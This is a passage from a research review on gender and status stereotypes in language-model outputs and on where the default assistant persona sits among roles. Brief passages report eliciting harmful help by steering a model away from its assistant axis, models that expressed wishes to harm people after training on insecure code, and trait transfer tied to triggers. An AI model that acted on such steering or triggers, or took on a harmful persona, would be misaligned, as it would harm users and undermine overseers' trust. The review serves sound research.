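Post-training is a plausible cause of the shift towards women, but this is unproven. Chen, Zhan and colleagues point out that GPT-2 XL, which predates modern post-training, made 82% of its characters men. That comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size, age and training text. OLMo 3 is a better test because its versions are stages of one model. But its base model already made women more common than in the real workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. The base model was also given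 a first-person opening to continue, while the later versions were given an instruction, which may account for some of the jump from the base model to the first post-trained version. The training examples don't easily explain the shift either. In the data for the first stage of post-training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations in the study leaned male.

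The order of the jobs tracks what people think of them, which suggests that models inherit some stereotypes from their training text. But post-training shifted the shares more than it should have if models simply inherited those stereotypes. The evidence fits the ranking coming largely from the text and something later moving the overall level, unevenly and by different amounts in different models.

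Newer models don't reliably do better. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and three by Mistral, at a temperature of 1. They let the model choose the occupation as well as the gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, education and social class, and measured how strongly these went together with Cramér's V:

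$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\cdot\min(k-1,\,r-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of profiles, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories in the two attributes (occupation and gender, for instance), and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if the attributes were unrelated. The researchers then rescaled $V$ so that a score above 1 exceeds the usual threshold for a large effect.

Gender and occupation scored 0.94 in GPT-4o and 1.07 in GPT-5. Gender and social class scored much lower, at 0.33 to 0.60 across the 12 models, which agrees with the finding on salaries. But the audit has no workforce baseline, so a model that copied the real labour market exactly would also score above zero. The score is also the same whether a model makes engineers mostly men or mostly women.

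The model was also prompted to write 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, so it could balance each list as it wrote. Writing in batches can considerably change the bias an audit measures. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) had models write stories in batches, and the gap between women and men was about 2%, while the gaps between ethnic groups exceeded 10%. A model that produces twelve women and twelve men in a batch of 24 stories might still produce a woman every time if it writes the stories one by one.

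### When grammar supplies the gender

German words for a person can be grammatically feminine (*die Person*) or masculine (*der Mensch*), regardless of the person's gender. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) gave eight small or older models six prompts that asked for a description of a person and mentioned no job or trait that might suggest a gender. They collected about 2,000 answers per model. Claude 3 Haiku described a woman 93% of the time, GPT-4o mini 64% and Mistral Nemo 28%.

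The noun strongly influenced some models. In GPT-4o mini's answers, the person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender 80% of the time. If half the prompts used each noun, that means about 94% of the people were women after *Person* and 34% after *Mensch*. An auditor who used only one noun would have reported a strong preference for women with *Person* or a clear preference for men with *Mensch*. In Claude 3 Haiku's answers, the genders matched 53% of the time, so the noun made little difference.

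German job titles are also ambiguous, because the masculine form can refer to a man or to a worker of either sex. A text about a teacher of unspecified gender may therefore look like a text about a man. When the prompts did include a stereotype, such as working on a construction site, the models chose the stereotyped gender in 58% to 68% of the answers that the researchers could classify, compared with 50% for an even split.

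Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, got around this in Italian by choosing job titles that are the same for men and women. They tested how a model interprets a pronoun rather than having it invent a person. In a typical prompt, a manager and an assistant talked on the phone because "she" was late, and the model had to say who was late. The researchers varied the pronoun and the order of the jobs, and ran 60 prompts 30 times each on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the pronoun was "she", Gemini chose the assistant every time and GPT-4o mini did so 97% of the time. When it was "he", GPT-4o mini chose the manager 94% of the time.

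When a prompt mentioned a chef and a sous-chef, Gemini took "she" to be the sous-chef 93% of the time. Yet when a later Gemini model invented chefs in English, most of them were women. The models and languages differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are easy to reconcile. The invented chef has no colleague to outrank, but when the prompt offers a senior and a junior job, the woman usually gets the junior one. A reversed gender stereotype among invented characters is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype about rank has gone.

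### Errors in classifying gender

When a model writes a story instead of filling in a form, researchers have to infer the character's gender, and each method has a different weakness. Counting pronouns doesn't work for first-person stories, which made up 15.9% of the stories in which Gadhia and colleagues had specified a gender. Chen, Zhan and colleagues inferred gender from names with 98.77% accuracy on 3,000 stories that they checked by hand, but only after dropping names that suit either sex. Gnadt and colleagues accepted a label only when a word count and a language model agreed. This left 18% of Mistral Nemo's answers to the stereotyped prompts unclassified, mostly because they used neutral language, which is arguably the best answer a model can give.

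Small error rates matter most for the most segregated jobs. If a classifier mistakes a share $e$ of women for men and the same share of men for women, a true share $p$ of women will appear as

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e.$$

The classifier for the OLMo 3 stories picked the wrong gender in 5.5% of cases and no gender in 4.0%. Without the stories it gave no gender, the error rate $e$ is about 5.7%. At that rate, a true share of 2% would appear as 7.5%, while a true share of 50% would be unchanged. These errors make carpenters look more mixed in gender than they are, which tends to hide stereotypes.

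All these methods also work poorly for people who are neither women nor men. The problem may rarely arise, because models hardly ever write about such people unless prompted to. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), none of 22 models used a newer pronoun such as "xe" unless the prompt contained one.

### Answering as someone else

In a role-playing audit, the researcher assigns the person's identity, so it doesn't have to be inferred. The difficulty is in choosing a baseline and wording the assignment. The best-known example, *Bias Runs Deep* by Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), tested four models, now long out of date, on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers assigned 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican". They worded the assignment in three ways, ran each version three times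 at a temperature of 0, and averaged the nine results. Their baseline was the persona of "a human", with which the models did as well as with no persona.

On GPT-3.5, the physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, and significantly lower on 23 of the 24 sets. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, its answer was no. The pattern did not follow every familiar stereotype, since the woman persona had the highest overall accuracy.

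For the disabled persona, 58% of the errors were refusals, in which the model usually said that a disabled person couldn't answer the question. Discarding refusals would hide the crudest form of the stereotype, but counting them only as errors would mix them with mistakes. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of personas on the questions that the model attempted as both. Large gaps remained. On college mathematics, the model scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

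A persona counted as showing bias if it did significantly worse on just one of the 24 sets. With so many comparisons, some drops will occur by chance, so the finding that 80% of personas showed bias is less impressive than it sounds. The size of the drop also depended on how the instruction was worded. The disabled persona's average drop was 53% with one of the three instructions, compared with 40% over all three. Averages across subjects could also hide an effect. The Asian persona lost little accuracy overall but scored almost 20% lower on some sets.

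Recent models show much smaller effects, at least on a different task. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) had models judge whether online posts were hateful while playing people of different races, genders and ages. The results differed only slightly from those with no persona. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B was right 75.5% of the time with its best persona and 76.6% with none. Judging posts is different from answering exam questions, so these results don't show that the large drops of 2023 have gone. A persona can also change the content of an answer without changing how often it is correct.

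### Whether persona effects carry over

In September 2026, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), published a test that measures changes in the answers themselves. They gave small open models a situation with two possible answers, A and B, and changed one attribute of the persona at a time, out of 57. The persona effect is the resulting change in the log odds of choosing A:

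$$d=\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{persona 1})}{P(B\mid\text{persona 1})}-\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{persona 2})}{P(B\mid\text{persona 2})}$$

They measured $d$ in seven pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version of it. In OLMo 3, post-training did more than make the model more responsive to personas, because it changed the effects of different attributes by different factors. The first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of the persona's gender in all three types.

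Post-training also more than doubled the odds that OLMo 3 would make a worker whose gender was unspecified a woman, even though it made gender matter less to how the model answered as a particular person. The two studies use different prompts and measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour in a role from the characters it invents.

Persona effects also depended heavily on the model, the wording and the rest of the description. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the pattern of changes from one model and applied it to another, it usually predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. Within a model, a pattern measured with one wording was less accurate under a new wording in all six pairs they tested, though changing only the examples in the prompt often didn't reduce accuracy. When they added an attribute to a full description of a person, it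 kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone, but they measured this in base models. An audit that uses only the prompt "You are a woman" may therefore greatly overstate the effect of gender on a detailed character.

The effects are also weak evidence about real people. On American survey questions, the models got the direction of the difference between two groups right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

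### Professional roles

Assigned identities such as "a woman" name a social group. It is harder to tell whether a role such as nurse or financial advisor also implies a gender or a class. Few audits address this, because most tests of expert prompts measure whether the prompts make answers more accurate.

Diep's counts of gendered words are one of the exceptions. The small business owner, like the classical musician, used masculine words more than feminine ones. Of its answers, 8.2% contained masculine words but no feminine ones, and 3.8% contained feminine words but no masculine ones. For the financial advisor, as for the neurosurgeon, these two shares were nearly equal. Here too, the words may describe people other than the character.

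Cao and colleagues tested whether a professional role changes the people a model invents. They repeated their audit after telling models to act as an expert in user research. They report no significant change in any of the 16 associations they measured, including the one between gender and occupation.

All 16 p-values lie between 0.597 and 0.997, which would be very unlikely in a test for change in either direction. They make sense if the test was only for a decrease, as the description of its purpose implies, and most of the associations grew stronger. If so, the value of 0.987 for gender and occupation points to an increase that would rarely occur by chance. The expert role may have made the invented people more stereotyped, and the published test could not have detected this.

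Adding a relevant profession to the role can also weaken a stereotype. When Gupta and colleagues changed "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal questions, and matched professions to other subjects in the same way, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect. The profession probably introduced a competing assumption, that lawyers know the law, which affected the answer more than the assumption about disability.

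None of these studies had a model play a nurse and an engineer, asked both the same questions, and compared the gender or status that their answers conveyed. Such an audit would need several wordings of each role and, as with role vectors, questions from outside both fields. It would also need the model's answers without a role, to show which of the two roles had changed its usual manner.

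## Finding where the default assistant stands among the roles

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues placed the default assistant on a map of 275 roles, which they built from the activations of three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The map shows which roles the assistant resembles when nobody assigns it one, whereas an audit that assigns a role can show only what the role changes.

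### A map of 275 roles

The roles include occupations (lawyer, engineer, secretary), types of person (teenager, narcissist) and non-humans (ghost, hive, whale). Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Each model also wrote 1,200 answers as the default assistant, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

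A judge model separated the answers that were fully in role from those in which the tested model took on some of the role but still identified as an AI. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations within each group, so one role can have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions make up what they call persona space. The first four account for 70% of the variation between role vectors in Gemma, the first eight in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. On ordinary chat answers, persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.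 The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the professional end. On the next nine components it was fairly close to the middle, between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end.

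Qwen's third component runs from caregivers, counselors and healers to hackers, spies and robots, and the default assistant sits near the middle. If a stereotype of caring women or technical men had strongly shaped the assistant, it might well sit towards one end. This is weak evidence against such an influence, because the researchers interpreted the components by looking at the roles at each end and did not test whether any component tracks gender.

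The first component might mean something else in another model, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the vectors $v_r$ for the set $R$ of fully played roles:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}v_r$$

At the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71.

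The axis depends on which roles are in the average. If the list includes ghosts and leviathans, a nurse and an engineer may both look similar to the assistant just because neither is a mythical creature. An axis that compared the assistant with the average profession would be more useful for studying occupational stereotypes, and it might point in quite a different direction.

### The assistant's neighbours and opposites

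The table lists the five roles whose vectors had the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the default assistant's activations.

| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
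| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

Most of the neighbours describe a function more than a job. Nobody publishes workforce statistics for generalists or synthesizers, and it's hard to think of a gender stereotype about them. The neighbours that are real occupations don't all suggest the same gender either. Teacher is close to Llama's assistant, while engineer is at the assistant's end of Gemma's first component. (Two of the paper's tables give different lists for that component in the chat version of Gemma, but engineer is on both.)

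Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 240 personality traits. Gemma's assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and meticulous, and Llama's to patient, diplomatic and supportive. So Llama's assistant seems the warmest of the three, and chat assistants may not all draw on the same mix of human characters.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* found a similar arrangement with a different test. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in 22 personas, then judged, as the default assistant, whether it had written each one. On average, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, and 0.05 for the pirate's. The further a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the less likely the model was to say it had written that persona's summaries (a correlation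 of −0.88).

Professors and academics were also close to the assistant, but so were the robot, the alien and the teenager. Librarians and professors are associated with different gender stereotypes, and aliens with no obvious one. The common feature of these personas is probably that they summarise news in fairly ordinary prose, unlike pirates and dragons, so much of the closeness may come from style.

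### Why closeness does not settle the question

Two vectors can be close overall but differ in the component that matters. Suppose the assistant's vector has a cosine of $c_1$ with the nurse vector, and the nurse vector has a cosine of $c_2$ with a gender direction. The assistant's own cosine with the gender direction can then be anywhere in the range

$$c_1c_2\pm\sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}.$$

With invented values of 0.8 for $c_1$ and 0.12 for $c_2$, the range is −0.50 to 0.69. Raising $c_1$ to 0.95 narrows the range to −0.20 to 0.42, so the assistant could be very close to the nurse and still lean in a masculine direction.

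If the part of the assistant's vector that it doesn't share with the nurse's pointed in a random direction, the answer would almost certainly be near $c_1c_2$, or about 0.10. But post-training doesn't change a model in random directions, and it might remove gender from the assistant by design or add some by accident.

The same reasoning applies to status. A consultant has a high-status job, and an assistant that resembles one might have picked up an educated person's vocabulary, a tendency to defer to wealthy users, or only the habit of giving advice. Lu and colleagues did not compare the assistant with gender or status directions, although their vectors would be a good starting point for that comparison.

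### Steering base models towards the assistant

The map describes chat models after post-training. To find out whether the assistant's resemblance to human professionals existed before that stage, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with axes taken from the chat versions.

They gave each base model five openings to continue. Three were about the speaker's purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about the speaker's traits, such as "I would describe myself as". The base models wrote 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the results into categories.

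Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and far fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. Both models' continuations about traits included more agreeable qualities, such as being friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis "mainly inherits from pre-existing helpful and harmless human personas", and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI. They reason that nobody had trained the base models to be assistants, so the axis's associations in those models must come from the text they were trained to predict. The persona space also looked much the same before post-training. When the researchers repeated the analysis with vectors from Gemma's base model, which they ran on the chat version's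 answers, the first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals.

However, the axis came from the trained models. The experiment shows how a base model responds to that direction, but not whether post-training created the assistant by moving the model along it. The axis is an average over many helpful, orderly answers. Adding it should make any text more helpful and orderly, and someone who describes their job in that tone is fairly likely to be a therapist or a consultant. The result could look much the same if the model had learned the assistant's manner mostly from new examples during post-training, as long as the base and trained models represent helpful prose in similar ways.

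To get around this, a researcher could instead start with the base model, find a direction that separates helpful professionals from other characters, and then check whether post-training moved the model's default answers along it.

The categories are also too broad to show the differences that matter most for stereotypes. One covers doctors, surgeons and nurses, and another covers lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. If steering had replaced every surgeon with a nurse, the total for the medical category would have stayed the same. The increase in agreeable traits isn't evidence of a stereotype on its own either. The continuations themselves could be more informative. There are 2,000 per model at each steering strength, and it would be easy to count how many speakers call themselves a mother, father, husband or wife.

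The assistant's resemblance to a therapist also has limits. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in long conversations with the three chat models. The chat models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code, but all three moved away from it when users wanted to talk through emotional problems. So the assistant may have a therapist's helpful tone without much of the emotional closeness, arguably the part of the job people most associate with women.

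### The biographies that Qwen invented

Lu and colleagues also steered the chat models away from the assistant. They gave the models 50 roles from the assistant's end of the axis and asked questions such as "What is your name?" and "Where did you come from?". Without steering, Qwen usually answered that it was a language model from Alibaba, even when the prompt had given it a profession, but when steered it often described a human life.

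When the model played an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. It used the name Evelyn Carter as a secretary and Dr. Elara Quinn as a nutritionist, and as a mentor it wrote that it had grown up in a small town in Alabama. Gemma's characters were mostly nonhuman, and Llama's were split evenly between human and nonhuman.

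In the handful of examples that the researchers selected for print, the secretary got a woman's name and the software developer got one that suits either sex, which is weak evidence of a stereotype. Their judge recorded whether a character was human, nonhuman or mystical, and the paper has no count of names, genders or birthplaces. The transcripts they describe releasing are from separate case studies, so counting would probably mean running the experiment again with their code. It would also take more answers, because the original design had only four prompts per role, and so only four answers about the secretary's name at a given steering strength.

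Even a full count would provide little evidence about the default assistant, because the prompt named a role and the steering pushed the model away from its usual identity. The biographies suggest what Qwen associates with a secretary or an economist once it stops identifying as Qwen, rather than an Alabama background that the default assistant already had.

### What the persona selection model predicts

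Why would an AI assistant resemble human professionals at all? According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a base model is like an author who can write a vast range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. More formally, the base model has a probability distribution over the personas that the assistant might turn out to be. Each training example, consisting of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, is evidence about which one it is. As an equation, this is Bayes' rule:

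$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\propto P(\text{persona})\,P(y\mid x,\text{persona})$$

Weight shifts toward personas that would probably give the answer $y$ and away from the others. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the assistant can differ from one conversation to the next.

The evidence most relevant to stereotypes comes from training that had unexpected side effects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Training on the old bird names made a 19th-century speaker more likely, so the model also took on other features of such a speaker.

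The assistant could pick up a gender in the same way. As an invented example, suppose half the characters a base model can write are women, and that 30% of the women and 15% of the men are patient helpers. A company then trains the model on patient, helpful answers that never mention gender. The women's share of the weight rises from 1/2 to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or 2/3. Training would have given the assistant a stereotype that the training examples didn't contain. If the company rewarded confident technical answers instead, the same process might make the assistant more masculine.

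Examples in which the assistant calls itself an AI would complicate this by giving more weight to AI characters. That might remove human gender from the assistant, but AI characters have associations of their own. Marks and colleagues report that features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model talks to users. Alexa has a woman's name, so an assistant could seem feminine because of earlier AI products rather than any human profession.

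Sometimes an assistant obviously borrows from humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, assigned to run a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. That outfit fits the stereotype of a businessman, but this is one anecdote, and the model may have described those clothes because of the job it was assigned.

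The theory also explains how a model could know a stereotype without its assistant sharing it. An author who knows the culture's stereotypes can write an open-minded character, just as an author who isn't sexist can write a sexist one.

That flexibility is also a weakness. One reader commented on an online copy of *the persona selection model* that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. A key piece of evidence is that training models to write insecure code also made them express a wish to harm people. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would have seemed equally right if the models had stayed friendly. A co-author replied that the code was too egregious to look careless, since about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file when nobody had asked for it. The reader conceded that the bird names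 were harder to explain away, but still thought that predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

The objection is even stronger for stereotypes. One could cite therapists to explain an assistant that seemed feminine, engineers for one that seemed masculine, and robots for one that seemed neither. A fair test would need a prediction made before anyone looked at the assistant. For example, a researcher could show several base models typical answers from post-training and measure how likely each model is to describe the writer as a woman. The models most likely to do so should then produce the most feminine assistants.

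Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They also warn that features learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than those added in post-training. If so, researchers will overestimate how much the assistant inherits from pre-training, and may miss stereotypes that post-training introduced.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives more direct evidence that traits can pass from human characters to the assistant. After models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant picked up some of the characters' traits, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. The persona selection model doesn't easily explain this, because a story about a human isn't evidence about who the assistant is, and a habit of mentioning crows is unlikely to point to any familiar type of person.

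This matters more for inheritance than the map does, because it shows a trait moving from a described person to the assistant. But the trait was a quirk about crows, not a social stereotype. A similar experiment on stereotypes would train a model on stories about patient nurses, most of them women, and test whether the assistant became more feminine as well as more patient.

### The assistant in 31 languages

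If the assistant draws on characters in the training text, it may draw on different ones in different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages from Qwen 3 32B. They used 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated.

The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate extractions in English had a cosine of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so the Swahili axis is somewhat noisier. But noise explains very little of the gap. If the errors are independent, correcting for them raises the similarity between Swahili and English only to about

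$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.886\times 0.969}}\approx 0.41.$$

The similarity correlated strongly (0.77) with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It averaged 0.85 for languages with over 1% of the pages and 0.58 for those with under 0.1%. The correlation was 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Chinese was the exception. It has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, so the default assistant and the played roles were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, since Qwen models decline or answer falsely on some politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They did not test this explanation.

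These differences in how the model represents its assistant are real, and they have some effect on behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues tried to get harmful answers by steering the model away from the assistant, steering with each language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering with the English axis.

But the differences aren't evidence of cultural stereotypes. A stereotype would mean, for instance, that the assistant took on traits in Swahili that people attribute to Swahili speakers. The study did not measure such traits or compare the axes with directions for nationality, gender or class. The link with the amount of text suggests a simpler explanation, that the model has learned the assistant less thoroughly in some languages. It was also worse at playing roles in those languages. The judge rated 82% of answers as fully in role in the languages with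 the most text and 38% in those with the least. No native speakers checked the prompts, so translation errors could add to the differences.

A study of cultural stereotypes would have to examine the assistant's character in each language. Native speakers could rate how warm, formal and deferential its answers to the same questions sound, and the researchers could compare those ratings with the traits the model associates with speakers of each language. They would also need answers from human writers for comparison, because an assistant that sounds more deferential in Japanese may just be using polite Japanese.

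## Measuring the gender and status that the assistant's manner suggests

Users don't see an assistant's activations, so whether they find its character feminine, masculine, deferential or authoritative depends on how it writes. Researchers have asked people how a model comes across, scored its text with a program, and examined how it describes itself. These methods can give different results. A model could write that it has no gender, strike most readers as slightly masculine and still get a feminine score from the program, because the associations built into the program can differ from those of readers.

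### Rating a model told to be neither masculine nor feminine

For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri recruited 1,060 American adults in October 2026. Each person had five three-minute text chats with one model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and the study collected 5,264 usable conversations. In each chat, the system prompt gave the model a number from 0 (very masculine language) to 6 (very feminine language). The topic was commuting, relationships, sports or anything the person liked. Participants then rated the model on the same scale and explained why. The researchers told them from the start that they were talking to an AI.

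| Style the prompt asked for | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 |

The ratings rise at every step, so readers noticed the styles, but the averages span only 2.5 of the 6 points on the scale. Models with a feminine prompt wrote longer replies, with interjections such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie". Models with a masculine prompt wrote brief, direct replies, which some people called logical and others rude.

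When the prompt asked for neither, the average rating was 0.27 points on the masculine side of the midpoint. With 737 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 2.64 to 2.82, so the lean is unlikely to be due to chance. It is small, though, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median rating was 3, the midpoint.

This rating doesn't describe the default assistant, as Fadaei and colleagues point out. Every model in the experiment had a gender number, and even a model with the number 3 received a description of the whole scale, along with instructions to sound as human as possible, write informally, keep messages under 200 characters and not reveal a name or gender. Those instructions rule out much of an assistant's usual manner, such as long, structured answers. The length limit may also have added to the masculine lean, since longer replies were typical of the feminine style. To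 measure the default assistant, the same people would have to rate its ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

### How much of the lean comes from the reader

Women rated the models as more masculine than men did when the prompt asked for neither a masculine nor a feminine style (p = 0.047), and the same was true at the neighbouring levels. Since the researchers assigned the styles at random, this suggests that the rating depends partly on the reader. Some of the participants' written explanations also suggest this. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

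Older experiments suggest that people lean towards seeing ChatGPT as male even before they have seen any of its output. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, showed people a short video of ChatGPT at work. When one group had to choose a gender for it, 75% chose male. When another group could also answer "neutral", 93% did so, 7% chose male and nobody chose female. Another 400 people saw no output and read only that ChatGPT was a chatbot that could hold conversations, then gave it a human first name. Of the names they considered male or female, 81% were male. The most popular was Chad, probably because it sounds like ChatGPT, but 78% were still male when names beginning with "Ch" were excluded.

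ChatGPT's writing style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though some of these people may have used it before. In experiments published in 1995 and 2006, about 75% of readers assumed that a fictional character was male when the story didn't indicate a gender. The same percentage chose male when they had to pick a gender for ChatGPT, so their answers may reflect little more than what English speakers assume about anyone unknown.

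Japanese has several words for "I", and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that the choice of word alone changed the gender people perceived in ChatGPT. Readers found one supposedly neutral form, *watashi* written in kanji, somewhat feminine.

A comparison with human writers would help separate the effect of the model's style from the reader's own assumptions. If the same participants also gave short, informal messages by people an average of 2.73, the models' style would not be unusual. In a pilot, Fadaei and colleagues labelled some partners as human and others as AI, but they used only the AI label in the main experiment, so the results can't show whether participants found the text masculine or simply think of AI as masculine.

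### Voice assistants and the expectation of service

People generally perceive Amazon's Alexa as female, unlike ChatGPT. Alexa and Apple's Siri have gendered names and voices, and critics connect the female gendering of assistants with domestic service, a role traditionally assigned to women. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* reports that many assistants still start with a female voice, and that such designs can shape expectations about who serves and who has authority. ChatGPT is also an assistant, which suggests that assisting alone does not make a machine seem female.

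Wong and Kim suspected that ChatGPT seemed male because their videos displayed competence, which people stereotypically associate with men. To test this, they showed 300 people a video of ChatGPT either summarising a text or comforting a user as a therapist might. Participants rated the comforting version 0.56 standard deviations more feminine, and its average rating fell on the feminine side of the scale. However, the scale's endpoints as printed in the paper are reversed relative to its interpretation, so the percentages from the other experiments are safer evidence. The same assistant may therefore seem masculine when it explains something and feminine when it consoles someone, even if its character hasn't changed.

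Perceived gender can also affect how people behave towards a machine. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* describes an experiment in which people exploited female-labelled AI agents more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled AI agents more than male-labelled humans.

### Scoring a text by who might have said it

A program can score far more text than a panel of readers. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, treat a text as something a speaker said and compute which kind of speaker makes it most probable. They take the probabilities from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For a text $s$ and a dimension $D$, the score is

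$$T_D(s)=\log\frac{P_{D^+}(s)}{P_{D^-}(s)}$$

Here $P_{D^+}(s)$ is the probability of the text together with an opening phrase from one end of the dimension, summed over all the phrases at that end, and $P_{D^-}(s)$ is the same sum for the other end. The score for human-like tone, HumT, compares "He said" and "She said" with "It said". If "Hello!" were three times as probable with the first two phrases combined as with "It said", its HumT score would be log 3, or about 1.1. SocioT uses the same formula for social closeness, warmth, gender and status.

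| Dimension | Phrases that raise the score | Phrases that lower it | Correlation with human-like tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My wife said" and similar | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
| Warmth | "The friend said", "The mentor said" and similar | "The enemy said", "The examiner said" and similar | 0.45 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
| Status | "He commanded", "He proclaimed", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He mentioned", "He asked" | −0.80 |

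The correlations come from datasets in which people said which answers they preferred. Answers that sounded more like a person talking also tended to sound warmer, socially closer, more feminine and lower in status. Cheng and colleagues conclude that human-like answers reinforce the stereotype that links women with low status.

### What the scores inherit from GPT-2

A feminine score means that GPT-2 assigns the text a relatively high probability after "She said". In Cheng and colleagues' examples, "Hello! How can I help you?" scores as feminine, while a sentence giving the date the Korean War began scores as masculine. GPT-2 learned from the web pages in its training data who tends to say such things, so even an assistant that had inherited nothing from any human role would get a feminine score whenever it greeted someone and offered to help.

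The five scores may also largely measure the same thing. Texts that score high on human-like tone, closeness, warmth and femininity contain more personal pronouns. Texts that score low on these contain more long words and analytical language, as do high-status texts. An answer that becomes more conversational will gain words like "I" and "you", which could move all five scores at once. *It's How You Ask* (2026) associates similar features with gender. Its instructions for imitating women's language specify more hedges and pronouns, and those for men's language specify directness and more words such as "the" and "these".

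The scores for human-like tone and femininity both use the phrase "She said", but this probably explains little of the correlation between them. A text that is unusually probable after "She said" scores higher on both, while one that is unusually probable after "He said" scores higher for human-like tone and lower for femininity. If the two phrases carry equal weight, these effects cancel out.

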